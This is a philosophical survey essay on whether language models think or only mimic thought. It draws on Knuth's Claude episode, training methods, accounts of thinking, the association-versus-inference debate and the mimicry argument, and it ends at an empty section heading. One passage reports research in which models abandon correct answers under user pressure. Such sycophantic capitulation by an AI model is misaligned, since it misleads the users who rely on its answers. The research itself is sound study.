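# Whether language models think or only mimic thinking

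## How language models produce text, and what the dispute is about

A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple numerical units, that has learned from written text to assign probabilities to what comes next. Chat systems such as ChatGPT and Claude are built around such networks. They now produce arguments and proofs that most readers would take as signs of thought if a person had written them. Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether such text is also a sign of thought when a machine produces it. Some hold that the systems do think, at least in some respects. Others hold that they only mimic thinking, and that their text has the form of thought because they learned from the writing of people who were thinking.

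An episode from February 2026 makes the dispute concrete. In *Claude's Cycles*, the computer scientist Knuth (2026) describes a problem he had worked on for several weeks. It concerns m³ points, each with three whole-number coordinates from 0 to m−1. Three one-way arrows leave every point, each raising a different coordinate by 1 (and taking m−1 back to 0). The task is to divide all the arrows into three round trips, each visiting every point exactly once, by a rule that works for every m above 2. Knuth had a solution for m = 3, and his friend Filip Stappers had found solutions by computer for m up to 16, but neither had a general rule. Stappers gave the problem, in Knuth's wording, to Claude Opus 4.6, a model Anthropic had released three weeks earlier, and told it to record its progress in a file after every program it ran.

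The file reads like a mathematician's working notes. Claude restated the problem in algebraic terms, then tried simple formulas and brute-force search and dropped both. By the twenty-fifth exploration, a randomised search was finding individual solutions but no rule, and Claude wrote "Need pure math". A little later it wrote "Maybe the right framing is: don't think in fibers", referring to the layers into which it had earlier sorted the points. On the thirtieth exploration it went back to a solution from ten explorations before and noticed that the choice of arrow in each layer depended on a single coordinate. Its next program gave correct round trips for m = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11. All this took about an hour. Stappers then checked every odd m up to 101, and Knuth supplied the proof. Claude got stuck on the even values and eventually could no longer write and run its own test programs correctly.

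On one reading, the model worked on the problem by trying things, seeing why they failed and changing its approach. Knuth himself writes that it "put on a new thinking cap". On the other reading, mathematicians have written down a great many remarks like "maybe the right framing is", and a system that learned from them will produce such remarks where they usually occur. *Is Anyone Home in the Machine?* (2026), an article in the advocacy outlet Science and Culture, raises the same worry, that a system that learns from written human thinking will naturally produce text that sounds like thinking.

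However, the remarks and the construction are different kinds of evidence. A model could easily imitate a remark like "Need pure math", but copying is a much less likely explanation for a working rule for an open problem, since Knuth knew of no solution to copy. A sceptic can still say that the model ran about thirty programs until one worked, with a person restarting it after errors, and that a correct result does not by itself show how the model reached it. The mathematician Gowers (2026) reports a similar case in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, in which this later model produced PhD-level research in about an hour without serious mathematical input from him.

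### How the text comes about

The network reads and writes tokens, units of text that are often whole words and sometimes parts of words ("unthinkable" might become "un", "think" and "able"). Each token enters as a list of numbers. In the transformer, the design that nearly all current models share, the network revises these lists layer by layer, and at each layer a mechanism called attention mixes into every token's list some information from the tokens before it, weighted by relevance. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use the sentence "The student chose the class because it was easy" to illustrate this: attention lets the list for "it" take up information from "class". The output of the last layer is a probability for every token in the vocabulary:

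P(next token | all the tokens so far)

After "To be or not to", most of the probability goes to "be".

A simple procedure outside the network then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it, and feeds the longer text back in. This random draw, called sampling, is why the same question can get different answers. Users and developers can adjust it with a setting called temperature. Lowering the temperature favors the likelier tokens, and raising it makes the probabilities more even. If two candidates have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the odds are 4 to 1. Halving the temperature squares the odds to 16 to 1, which lowers the less likely token's probability to about 0.06. Claude wrote its notes on Knuth's problem this way, token by token, with each new probability depending on all the text before it, including the printed results of the programs.

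The network learns to give good probabilities through training. Developers feed it real text and compare its probabilities with the token that actually follows. They measure the error as the loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the true next token and ln is the natural logarithm. Take the sentence "She filled the kettle and put it on the stove." After "She filled the", suppose the network gives "kettle" a probability of 0.05, since "glass" or "bath" would also fit. The loss on that token is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. After "She filled the kettle and put it on the", suppose it gives "stove" a probability of 0.5. The loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. A probability of 1 would give a loss of zero, and the loss grows without limit as p approaches zero, so confident mistakes produce large losses. The losses for these two tokens add up to about 3.69, which is −ln(0.05 × 0.5), so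 reducing the total loss over a text is the same as making the whole text more probable. After each batch of examples, an optimisation algorithm slightly adjusts the network's weights, the numerical strengths of its connections, in the direction that lowers the loss. Developers repeat this over a corpus that often runs to trillions of words.

The formula rewards only the token that the writer used. "Glass" would have made an equally good sentence, but here the network gets no credit for any probability it gives to "glass". This stage, called pretraining, is therefore imitation in a strict sense, because the network improves only to the extent that its probabilities match what people wrote. The formula does not constrain how the network arrives at those probabilities, and much of the disagreement is about that process.

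### What post-training adds

Pretraining produces what Millière and Buckner call a base model, which is good at continuing text but bad at following instructions. Given a question, it may continue with more questions. An early remedy was to present the conversation as a document for the model to continue. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) describes how developers do this. They put a passage that the user does not see before the user's question. The passage introduces a dialogue between a user and a clever, knowledgeable AI and gives a few sample exchanges, and the base model continues the script. Shanahan therefore insists on distinguishing the bare network from the chat system around it, since a claim that is true of one may be false of the other.

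Developers now rely mainly on post-training, that is, further training of the base model. In its simplest form they assemble prompts together with good responses and carry on with next-token prediction on these, using the same loss. This is still imitation, only of a better-chosen kind of text. (Other models often write the examples nowadays, which makes it imitation at one remove.)

Training on human ratings uses people's rankings of several responses to the same prompt, rather than a target text to match. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict these preferences, and then adjust the language model so that responses with high predicted scores become more probable. The ratings still depend on human impressions, so a response that merely looks thoughtful can get a good rating. A defender of the mimicry reading can fairly say that this stage trains the model to appear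 thoughtful.

That complaint applies much less to reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, which rewards correct answers. In *2025*, a review of the year, the software developer Willison (2025) dates the method's rise to OpenAI's o1 model of September 2024 and calls reasoning a signature feature of models from nearly every major laboratory since. The model writes many attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or code that must pass a test. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the successful attempts and lowers it for the rest. If four of sixteen attempts reach the right answer, training reinforces those four, however clumsy or strange their working looks, without comparing them to a human solution. The method does start from imitation, because pretraining has already shaped the network that writes the attempts, and it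 can't reward an approach the network never tries.

Current flagship models combine these methods. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 model, credits pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment work. After such training, the network still outputs probabilities for the next token, but they no longer estimate how a human text would continue. Shanahan's description of a language model as a model of the statistics of human text was therefore more accurate for the systems of 2022 than it is for current ones. He added that his point still holds after training on human feedback, but he wrote before rewarding correct answers became standard practice. Anyone who makes the same point today needs to address this kind of training.

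### Thinking and its near relations

In this dispute, thinking means the activity of working something out, or of going from one thought to another because of what the thoughts are about. It differs from intelligence, which is how well a system copes with some range of problems. People can think hard but badly, and a pocket calculator does sums very well although nobody says it thinks. Thinking also differs from understanding, which is a grasp of what something means or why it is true. Someone can spend a week thinking about a theorem without understanding it.

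The word "consciousness" causes the most confusion because it covers two things. Masley (2026), in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, borrows the philosopher Ned Block's terms for them. Phenomenal consciousness is first-person experience, or what it is like to be a particular creature. Access consciousness is the availability of information to many parts of a mind at once. Masley claims that current models think and understand, but does not assume or argue that they have experiences.

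Public debate has often treated whether language models think and whether they are conscious as one question. When the Google engineer Blake Lemoine announced in 2022 that the language model LaMDA was sentient, he meant, according to Science and Culture, that it was conscious and self-aware and could think and feel. Millière and Buckner report an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current models are unlikely to be conscious, but no such consensus about whether they reason. A lack of consciousness would rule out thinking only if thinking required experience, and that claim needs its own argument.

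### What the mimicry objection claims

People who say that a model is "just mimicking" may be making any of three claims, and the claims need quite different support.

The boldest claim is that language models do not think. It is about the systems themselves, and defending it means saying what thinking requires and showing that models lack it. Shanahan's paper contains a clear early example of a related claim, about knowledge rather than thought. A bare model given the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was" will continue with "Neil Armstrong". Shanahan argues that the model is really being asked which words are likely to follow those words in the body of English text, and that a system that only predicts sequences does not "really" know who walked on the Moon. He explicitly does not extend this claim to every possible system that contains a language model.

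A more modest version, the no-evidence claim, is that a model's output gives no reason to believe that it thinks, usually on the ground that training already explains the output. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) sets out this pattern of argument and then criticises it. A person's report of pain is normally evidence of pain. But a model has learned to continue text that is full of such reports, so it would produce them whether or not it felt anything, and we don't need to suppose that it feels pain to explain them. The paper finds this plausible for reports of experience but much less persuasive for reasoning, because producing the right continuation of a logical argument may itself require reasoning.

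The weakest version of the mimicry claim is that a model's output is weaker evidence of thinking than the same words would be from a person. Grzankowski and colleagues grant something close to this. When we meet a person face to face, we can argue from our own case, because they have a body like ours and act as we do. With a chatbot we have less to go on. The training data is another reason to treat the output as weaker evidence. Few people could write convincing notes on a problem without thinking about it, but a model was trained on more such notes than any living person has read.

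Probability theory makes the difference between the two claims about evidence exact. Words are evidence that their writer is thinking to the extent that a thinking writer would be more likely to produce them than an unthinking one. The ratio of those two likelihoods multiplies the prior odds that the writer is thinking. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a person who is thinking about Knuth's problem has a 0.5 chance of producing notes like Claude's, and a person who is not thinking about it has a 0.005 chance. The ratio is 100. If an unthinking model would be just as likely to produce the notes as a thinking one, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, which is the no-evidence claim. If the chances for a model are 0.5 and 0.1, the ratio is 5. The notes are then much weaker evidence than they would be from a person, but they still raise a probability of 50 per cent to about 83 per cent.

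The no-evidence claim does not imply that models lack thought, because a system might think without giving outsiders any usable sign of it. Critics of the mimicry view often attack the stronger claim that models do not think, while its defenders fall back on the no-evidence claim, and both sides believe they have won.

The suspicion that machines only mimic thinking is much older than language models. Descartes, in a passage that Millière and Buckner quote, thought it inconceivable that a machine could reply sensibly to whatever was said to it, so he would have accepted fluent conversation as a way to tell people from machines. Ada Lovelace, writing in 1843 about Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine, held that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Alan Turing answered her in the 1950 paper that proposed his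 conversational test. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT published ELIZA, a program whose best-known script played a psychotherapist by finding keywords and rearranging the user's sentences. If a user typed "I am unhappy", it might ask how long they had been unhappy. People confided in it, which dismayed Weizenbaum, and ELIZA became the standard warning that conversation can suggest a mind where there is only a short list of rules. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors gave the suspicion its current slogan in 2021 when they called language models "stochastic parrots", although Millière and Buckner point out that their main concern was linguistic meaning, not rote repetition. Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA's rules himself, whereas nobody wrote a rule that made Claude give up on fibers. Lovelace's objection was in effect that the programmer had done the thinking, while the modern objection is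 that the people who wrote the training text did it.

### Deflationists and inflationists

Grzankowski and colleagues call the two camps inflationism and deflationism. Inflationism holds that at least some attributions of mental states to language models are accurate or appropriate, and deflationism denies this. The definitions are lopsided, since a single well-founded attribution of a belief would make inflationism true.

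Among current inflationists, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go furthest. They argue that models literally answer questions, and that answering a question involves a whole network of beliefs and intentions. They take no position on consciousness. Masley argues that models think and understand. Grzankowski and colleagues defend a "modest inflationism", in which they allow that models have beliefs and desires, on undemanding accounts of what those are, but urge caution about attributing experience to them.

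It is harder to choose one person to represent the deflationary side, because its members mostly deny particular claims. Bender and Alexander Koller deny that a system can learn meaning from text alone. Subbarao Kambhampati and his colleagues doubt that the intermediate steps a model writes out are good evidence of reasoning. The philosophers Stoljar and Zhang argue that models cannot think about the world outside language, because facts about the statistics of the word "bananas" are no basis for conclusions about bananas. Millière and Buckner note that this argument does not rule out the possibility that models think about words.

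Many authors reach different verdicts on different capacities. Gaurav Suri and Jay McClelland, whose book *The Emergent Mind* is discussed in Science and Culture, say that these models' thinking resembles ours in some ways but not in others, and that today's systems generally lack goals of their own. According to Millière and Buckner, Patrick Butlin would count many systems built on language models as agents, because feedback makes them better at reaching goals over several steps, but would deny that most of them have desires in any full sense. Emma Borg accepts that a model's sentences have meaning, inherited from the community whose words it uses, but denies that the model has the kind of intentionality that conscious understanding would require.

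## What counts as thinking

If thinking is moving from one thought to another because of what the thoughts are about, it still isn't clear what makes a state a thought, or what sort of "because" is enough. Philosophers answer these questions differently, so a language model may count as a thinker on one account but not on another.

### Four accounts

Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that to think about what you are doing is to be disposed to do it well in varied circumstances, which includes noticing and correcting mistakes and coping with surprises. On this dispositional account, thoughtful action has no second, hidden activity of thinking behind it. Ryle imagines a drunk chess player who makes the one move that upsets his opponent's plan. The spectators can judge whether the move was luck by considering his other moves and what he would have done in other positions, without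 knowing what went on in his head.

Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett also start from behaviour. On their interpretive account, a system has thoughts if and only if the best way to make sense of its behaviour is to credit it with beliefs and desires and expect it to act reasonably on them. Dennett called this taking the intentional stance. To predict a chess computer's move, for example, we suppose that it wants to win and knows the rules, work out the best move, and expect it to make that move. Rationality is part of the definition because an interpreter could not decide which beliefs to attribute to a system without assuming that it is mostly rational. Davidson was stricter, and held that only a creature able to interpret the speech of others has thoughts.

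Other philosophers define thinking by what happens inside the system. On the transition account, thinking is a series of internal states that are about things, each leading to the next because of its role or structure. The functional version defines each state by its causes and effects. A state is the belief that it is raining if rain tends to cause it and if, together with a wish to stay dry, it tends to lead to picking up an umbrella. The language-of-thought version, which Jerry Fodor made famous, adds that the states have parts arranged like the words of a sentence, and that the system moves between states by rules that depend on that arrangement. Such a system can infer "the ground is wet" from "if it rained, the ground is wet" and "it rained" by their form alone.

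Finally, some hold that a process is thinking only if someone consciously experiences it. John Searle, who devised the Chinese Room thought experiment, defended a weaker version, on which the states involved must at least be able to become conscious. The strict version has trouble with cases like that of the mathematician Henri Poincaré. He reported that an important idea about a class of functions came to him as he stepped onto a bus, when he had not been consciously working on it. The strict version rules out that he had been thinking about the functions without knowing it, so it implies that whatever led to the idea was not thinking.

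### Four test cases

The accounts give different verdicts on a pocket calculator, a chess engine, a daydream and a language model.

| Account | Calculator | Chess engine | Daydream | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispositional | No | Only at the board | Hard to fit | Depends on how well it copes with variation |
| Interpretive | No | Dennett yes, Davidson no | The daydreamer has thoughts | Probably, for Dennett |
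| Transition | Only if its states really stand for numbers | Only if its states really stand for positions | Yes, on the functional version | Depends on what its states are about |
| Conscious activity | No | No | Yes | Probably not |

The calculator is easy to exclude on the accounts that start from behaviour. It only does sums, and anyone can predict its answers from the rules of arithmetic without assuming that it wants to get them right. It is harder to exclude on the transition account, because it does move between states by rules that respect what the states stand for. Defenders of that account have to add that the states stand for numbers only because people built and use the device that way. They could say the same of a chess engine, but the engine also handles positions that nobody has ever seen, and Ryle's spectators would find the pattern they were looking for in its play.

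The daydream raises the opposite problem. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationism in the Philosophy of Mind* cites Thomas Hobbes's discussion of "mental discourse" as an example of how early modern philosophers used association to explain why one conscious thought follows another. Hobbes describes a conversation about the English Civil War in which someone suddenly asked what a Roman penny was worth. He worked out that the handing over of King Charles had reminded the speaker of the handing over of Christ, which had reminded him of the thirty pieces of silver. The speaker hadn't inferred anything, but it would be strange to deny that he had been thinking. Ryle's account doesn't help much here because a daydream is not a performance that can go well or badly. The interpretive account implies that a daydreamer has thoughts, since people do make sense as believers, but it doesn't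 tell us whether these ten minutes at the window were spent thinking, because it applies to a whole creature over time. We can, however, ask whether a single episode was conscious or moved from one contentful state to another.

These accounts disagree most about language models. Someone watching Claude work on Knuth's problem could predict much of its behavior by supposing that it wanted a rule for every m and had seen its simple formulas fail, and nobody could do as well by calculating with the weights. A follower of Ryle would look at the whole record, including the even values of m on which Claude got stuck and its eventual failure to run its own programs. A defender of the conscious account would say that none of this matters, and that if current models have no experiences, they don't think, however well they perform.

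### The argument from rationality

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn't think*, argue for the negative answer from two premises:

1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational.
2. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational.

Therefore ChatGPT does not think.

The argument is valid, because a thinking ChatGPT would have to be both rational and not rational. Here, a thinker is rational if most of its inferences are correct, and an inference is correct if the beliefs it starts from entail or confirm the belief it ends with.

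They support the second premise by arguing that statistics about the word "bananas" are no basis for conclusions about bananas. Drawing such conclusions would confuse a word with the thing it names, which logicians call a use-mention fallacy. An example is concluding that bananas have seven letters because the word "bananas" does. The model would commit this fallacy with every belief it formed about the world.

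Stoljar and Zhang allow that the model's conclusions might also be about words. Its inferences about tokens could then be correct, but they think this gives little support to the view that ChatGPT thinks. By their definition, however, a system that mostly draws correct conclusions about tokens is rational, so their second premise would be false and they could claim only that ChatGPT doesn't think about the world. The premise also assumes that the model's evidence is only about words. Yet people learn a great deal about the world from text, as when they read a manual on growing bananas. Whether a model can do something similar depends on what its internal states are about, which is a separate dispute.

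They intend the first premise to hold only in general, so it is compatible with the errors people commonly make. They defend it by arguing that if we could find no case in which an individual's evidence supported its conclusions, we would do better to suppose that it wasn't a thinker than that it was a hopelessly irrational one.

*How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) rejects the premise that an irrational model doesn't think. It argues that to be irrational is to make incorrect inferences, and that making inferences, even incorrect ones, is a way of thinking. So if a model is irrational, it thinks. A teacher who finds a bad inference in a student's homework doesn't conclude that the student failed to infer anything. The paper finds that three quite different theories of inference all allow for incorrect inferences. Paul Boghossian holds that to infer is to take one's premises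 to support one's conclusion, and people can take a bad reason to be a good one. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum hold that inference requires formal rules built into the mind, but a built-in rule could be a fallacy, such as passing from "if it rained, the ground is wet" and "the ground is wet" to "it rained". Cameron Buckner allows inference by similarity, and describes lions that have learned to attack giraffes stuck in a sandy riverbed. If the sand is slightly too shallow one morning and a giraffe kicks the lioness in the head, she has still made an inference, though an incorrect one.

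This reply is convincing about single inferences, but Stoljar and Zhang were asking about a system that never gets anything right. Ryle pointed out that there can be counterfeit coins only where there are genuine ones. Stoljar and Zhang could likewise say that a bad inference counts as an inference because the thinker makes good ones elsewhere. This answer fits the interpretive account, because an interpreter who found no sense anywhere in a system's behaviour would have no grounds for attributing beliefs to it. It fails on the transition account, because a machine with only fallacious rules would still move from thought to thought by rule. The dispute over the first premise is therefore largely about which account of thinking is right.

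### Thinking by association

Gottlieb and colleagues suspect that language models, if they think at all, think only by association, as when the thought of a war brings to mind a penny, and that this thinking is neither rational nor irrational. They assume for this purpose that thinking need not be conscious and that models have states that represent the world. They admit that the second assumption is controversial and do not try to defend it.

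An association is a direct causal link between two mental states, so that one brings up the other without any rule or further thought in between. "Salt" brings up "pepper". The link is not itself a judgment, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationist Theories of Thought* explains, so a person in whom "toucan" brings up "green" need not be judging that toucans are green. An inference, by contrast, depends on how the thoughts bear on one another. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, by Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), also classes language models as associative. They argue that models produce plausible hypotheses from learned associations, and that this looks like inference to the best explanation because the training texts contain so much human reasoning. Gottlieb and colleagues, though, base their case on associations between mental states,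 not on the weighted connections that make up every neural network. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a network of such connections can also implement a classical rule-following computer.

To tell association from inference, Gottlieb and colleagues ask what can change a transition. Two procedures weaken an association. In extinction, the trainer repeatedly presents one item without the other, so that a dog trained to salivate at a bell gradually stops when no food follows. Counterconditioning attaches the opposite value to something, as when a shock collar puts a dog off leaving the yard. Reasons do not weaken an association once it is established; John Locke observed that "it is not in the power of reason to help us". Someone who was sick after eating lutefisk will feel ill at the smell of it, even after learning that the cause was poison in the sauce. Gottlieb and colleagues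 count a transition as associative if only extinction or counterconditioning can directly change it. They say "directly" to exclude interventions like brain surgery, which would disrupt inferences and associations alike.

They then go through the ways of changing a language model:

- **Further pretraining** they classify as extinction. A toy model that has seen only the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will follow "sleep" with "furiously". After enough training on Wikipedia, where the two words rarely meet, it will answer "peacefully".
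- **Fine-tuning** on human ratings they classify as counterconditioning. If a model replies "that's a stupid question" and raters keep giving this low scores, the reply acquires a negative value and disappears.
- **Sampling settings** such as temperature change the output without acting on any particular transition. They compare this to electrodes that make someone think of food whenever they try to do algebra.
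- **Chatting** is, they admit, the hard case, since a user can give a model what look like reasons. They deny that it is rational modulation, because the model's weights stay fixed during a conversation.

The first two classifications support the argument less than they seem to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that associative learning can produce a structured thought as well as an association. A child whose father always cooks when he gets home may come to associate his arrival with dinner, but may also learn that if the father is home, dinner will come soon. Even if all training is a kind of conditioning, it might therefore produce a system that draws inferences. The argument also needs the claim that reasons never change what the model does, so it depends almost entirely on the classification of chatting.

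### Giving a model a counterexample

Gottlieb and colleagues grant that models learn within a conversation. Given the pairs 1 and 3, 2 and 5, 3 and 7, a model will match 4 with 9, and they agree that this does not look much like associative learning. But they object that a reason can move a thinker only if the thinker believes it. They place a model's beliefs in its weights, which don't change during a conversation. So they conclude that even a good reason supplied by a user can't be the model's reason for changing its answer. They also consider whether the network's attention mechanism might respond to reasons, and reply that we would first have to know whether inferences guide it.

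In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models define 20 ordinary concepts and correct the definitions. One copy of a model looked for a counterexample to a definition, and another copy revised the definition to deal with it. Against "A game is an activity done for fun", a model produced the case of a stressed professional who plays poker without enjoying it. All five human judges accepted this as a good counterexample. The copy that revises the definition gets a single description of the case, without the repeated exposure involved in the extinction of a conditioned response, and nobody rewards or punishes it. The content of the case determines what needs changing in the definition.

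Fixed weights show that nothing lasting has changed in a language model, but the model may still have made an inference. Henry Molaison, the patient known as H.M., could hardly form lasting memories after brain surgery in 1953, but he could understand what people told him and discuss it briefly. If he had withdrawn a claim on hearing a counterexample, we would say that he had understood it, even if he forgot it a few minutes later. During a conversation, a language model has the counterexample in its input text and in the network activity that this text produces. Gottlieb and colleagues count momentary judgements as thoughts, alongside standing beliefs, so it is unclear why only what is in the weights should be able to influence the model.

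They could answer that the user has only changed the input. In a fresh conversation the model will give its old definition again, so the old transition is still there. That is true, but the same standard would misclassify the lutefisk example. The sick feeling counted as an association because it persisted while the person had the reason in mind. A model that drops its definition when the counterexample is present does not behave like someone who knows about the poison and still feels sick.

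It is also unclear whether the model responds to the reason or would have changed its answer anyway. *The Counterexample Game* instructed models to revise definitions whether or not the counterexamples were good, and human judges accepted only 32 per cent of a sample of counterexamples from the early rounds. The definitions grew from 11 words to 95 over 50 rounds, but their accuracy, as rated by Claude Opus 4.5, stopped improving after about two rounds.

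Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested this doubt more directly on four small open models. When a model had answered a question correctly, they suggested a wrong answer and asked whether it was sure. When it had answered wrongly, they gave it a note with relevant evidence. Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 70.5 per cent of its correct answers under pressure and corrected 60.7 per cent of its wrong ones when given evidence. Qwen3-8B abandoned only 17.1 per cent of its correct answers but corrected 53.7 per cent of its wrong ones. On numerical problems, Qwen3's rates were 3.9 and 67.3 per cent. The two rates come from different questions, and a note may practically contain the answer, so some corrections could be mostly copying. Even so, Qwen3's behaviour is hard to explain if evidence affects a model no more than pressure does, though that is much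 easier to believe of Llama. The researchers also found that pressure and evidence work through many of the same internal components, and that training models to resist pressure often made them less responsive to evidence.

*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) adapts a test from neuroscience to distinguish inference from learned association. The player sees one of four nonsense words, such as "baf" or "zir", answers "left" or "right", and learns whether it has won money. Then all the correct answers switch sides without warning. A player that has only associated each word with a side must relearn the words one at a time, while a player that infers a general switch from its first mistake can get the other words right immediately. People did this more often than models, and large models did it more often than small ones. In the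 sessions that Zeng and Wang classed as showing inference, the models' accuracy rose from almost zero on the first trial after the switch to about 80 per cent on the next. Because they selected these sessions for that recovery, the share of sessions that qualified is more informative than the 80 per cent. In a group of open models, 16.2 per cent of sessions qualified, whereas at most about 5 per cent should qualify by luck under their statistical test. After Zeng and Wang trained these models further on similar games, using only next-token prediction, the share rose to 76.1 per cent.

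That last result is hard to reconcile with the view that models only associate. Gottlieb and colleagues classify further next-token training as extinction, but here it produced models that could reverse a whole set of responses after a single error, with their weights fixed during the game. In most sessions before that training, however, the models behaved much as the associative view predicts. A more defensible position is that language models both associate and respond to reasons, and that how far they respond to reasons varies with the model and the task.

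### Is the dispute about words?

Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with his conversational test. *A Perspective on Large Language Models, Intelligent Machines, and Knowledge Acquisition* (2024) traces the contradictory verdicts on language models mainly to different notions of intelligence and knowledge. *Why LLMs Cannot Think and How to Fix It* (2025) defines "thought" and then tries to prove that current models cannot, by design, form a thought in that sense. Someone who uses the word more loosely could accept the proof and still say that models think. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Critique of some recent philosophy of LLMs' minds*, criticizes a well-known paper on language and thought in these models for using "thought" to mean a kind of linguistic competence. When critics object that mere association isn't cognitive enough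 to be thinking, Gottlieb and colleagues also suspect a verbal dispute. They reply that people say "that made me think of lawyers" when one idea has simply brought up another.

The philosopher David Chalmers has suggested testing whether a dispute is verbal by banning the disputed word and seeing whether any disagreement remains. Without the word "think", Stoljar and Zhang would still say that a model's evidence is only about words, and their critics could still deny it. People would also still disagree about whether a model responds to a counterexample as a reason or merely as more text, and about whether models have experiences. These disagreements are about the systems themselves, so the dispute over whether models think is not merely verbal.

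If both sides agreed on every fact about a language model, including whether it has experiences, part of their remaining disagreement would be about how to use the word "think". The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra compared the question of whether machines think to the question of whether submarines swim. Engineers know how submarines move, and speakers of the language decide whether to call that swimming. The choice of word matters more for "think", because people who hear that a system thinks will expect it to respond to reasons and handle unfamiliar versions of a problem. But both sides would already know from the facts how far those expectations were justified.

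There could also be something left to discover about human thinking. "Thinking" may be a name for whatever people do when they think, and both sides could know everything about a language model without knowing what that is. Similarly, someone could know all about whales but not enough about fish to say whether whales are fish. If most human thinking turned out to be more like the step from the war to the penny than like a proof, the case that language models think would become stronger without any new fact about the models.

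## What mimicry is, and when imitating an activity amounts to doing it

People who call a language model a mimic rarely explain what mimicry is. The philosophers Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) take a definition from evolutionary biology in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*. Monarch butterflies are poisonous, and birds learn to avoid their orange and black wings. Viceroy butterflies have very similar wings. In the textbook account (the real biology is probably messier), viceroys evolved these wings because birds avoid anything that looks like a monarch.

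In this example the monarch is the original. It has a visible feature that normally indicates a hidden property, here being poisonous. The mimic has a similar visible feature. The resemblance counts as mimicry if the best explanation for it is that an audience treats the original's feature as a sign of the hidden property and responds to the likeness. This explanation does not depend on whether the mimic also has the hidden property.

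Mimicry in this sense is narrower than imitation. If you cross a stream by stepping on the same stones as the person ahead, you imitate them but don't mimic them, because you do it to keep your feet dry, not to affect an audience. The audience doesn't have to be fooled. A parrot's "hello" is mimicry even though nobody mistakes it for a person's. A mimic may also have the hidden property. A viceroy that was poisonous to some birds would still be a mimic, as long as the birds' reaction to monarchs better explained why its wings look like theirs.

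The simplest artificial example of mimicry is a toy that says "hello" when a child switches it on. In people, the word normally indicates an intention to greet. The toy has no intentions, and its designers chose the sound because they knew how children would hear it. Schwitzgebel and Pober argue that language models have the same structure. When asked for the capital of California, ChatGPT answers "Sacramento" because training has modelled its output on text in which people say so, for users who will read the output as an answer. A person who gives that answer probably knows the capital, but Schwitzgebel and Pober argue that we can't infer the same from the model's answer alone. They contrast this with a child who hears the made-up word "blicket" in the presence of an unfamiliar object and repeats it. The child is also copying, but repeats the word because they understand that it is for that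 object.

### The argument about aliens and robots

Schwitzgebel and Pober developed the definition for an argument about consciousness. Suppose aliens land who communicate, cooperate and pursue complicated goals about as well as we do. Schwitzgebel and Pober assume that such beings have evolved or will evolve at least a thousand times in the observable universe, or roughly once per billion galaxies. If humans were the only conscious ones among them, we would be suspiciously lucky, as if we were at the exact centre of the universe. Cosmologists assume by default that we don't occupy a special position, and this Copernican assumption extends naturally to consciousness. So unless we have a specific reason for doubt, we should take the aliens to be conscious, even if we know almost nothing about how they work inside.

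Now suppose that a robot rolls off a factory floor and greets us just as the alien did. If its makers built it to copy human behaviour, we do have a specific reason for doubt:

1. In cases of mimicry, the mimic's visible feature is not normally sufficient grounds for inferring that it has the hidden property.
2. An important range of AI systems are consciousness mimics, meaning that they have features suggestive of consciousness which they owe to this kind of modelling on conscious beings.
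3. Therefore, in these systems, we cannot infer consciousness from the features that would normally indicate it in humans.

The same behaviour can therefore justify attributing consciousness to an alien but not to a robot. If an alien that had never met a human talked about its pain, it would not have got the idea from us, whereas a robot could have. Schwitzgebel and Pober accept that if an alien and a robot were alike in everything that matters for consciousness, either both would be conscious or neither would. The robot's history affects only what we are justified in believing while we don't know what matters for consciousness.

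This is only a claim that evidence is lacking, so the robot could still be conscious. Schwitzgebel went further in an earlier blog post, *How the Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness Works* (2024). He added that any other argument for machine consciousness will be highly contentious for the foreseeable future, and concluded that we are not justified in attributing consciousness to these systems. Eddy Nahmias objected in a comment on the post that at some point the best or only way to mimic a property might be to reproduce it.

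The published paper allows that a mimic can have the property it imitates. If the easiest way to grow a monarch's wing pattern were to produce a chemical that was also poisonous, the mimic would be poisonous. An audience can also push a mimic towards having the property, as when predators get better at spotting fakes and the fakes have to improve. A mimic could deceive a god-like observer only by acquiring the hidden property. But most audiences are far from god-like, and a toy that says "hello" can delight a child who knows it is a toy.

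The second premise is easier to accept for a base model than for a current chat system. Schwitzgebel and Pober point out that a base model would respond differently if the human texts were different, even if the world were the same. The same is true of someone who knows California only from books. If she had read in all those books that Fresno was the capital, she would say Fresno, yet we still count her as knowing that it is Sacramento. Schwitzgebel and Pober could answer that what she says comes from a belief, not from pressure to resemble the sentences in her books. But then their argument depends on whether a model has anything like a belief, and the model's dependence on text can't settle that. They also accept that rewarding correct answers and successful action makes a model less of a pure mimic, though they think the core of current models still comes from pretraining. In their view,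 the argument would not apply to systems that learned mainly by engaging with the world directly.

### What carries over to thinking

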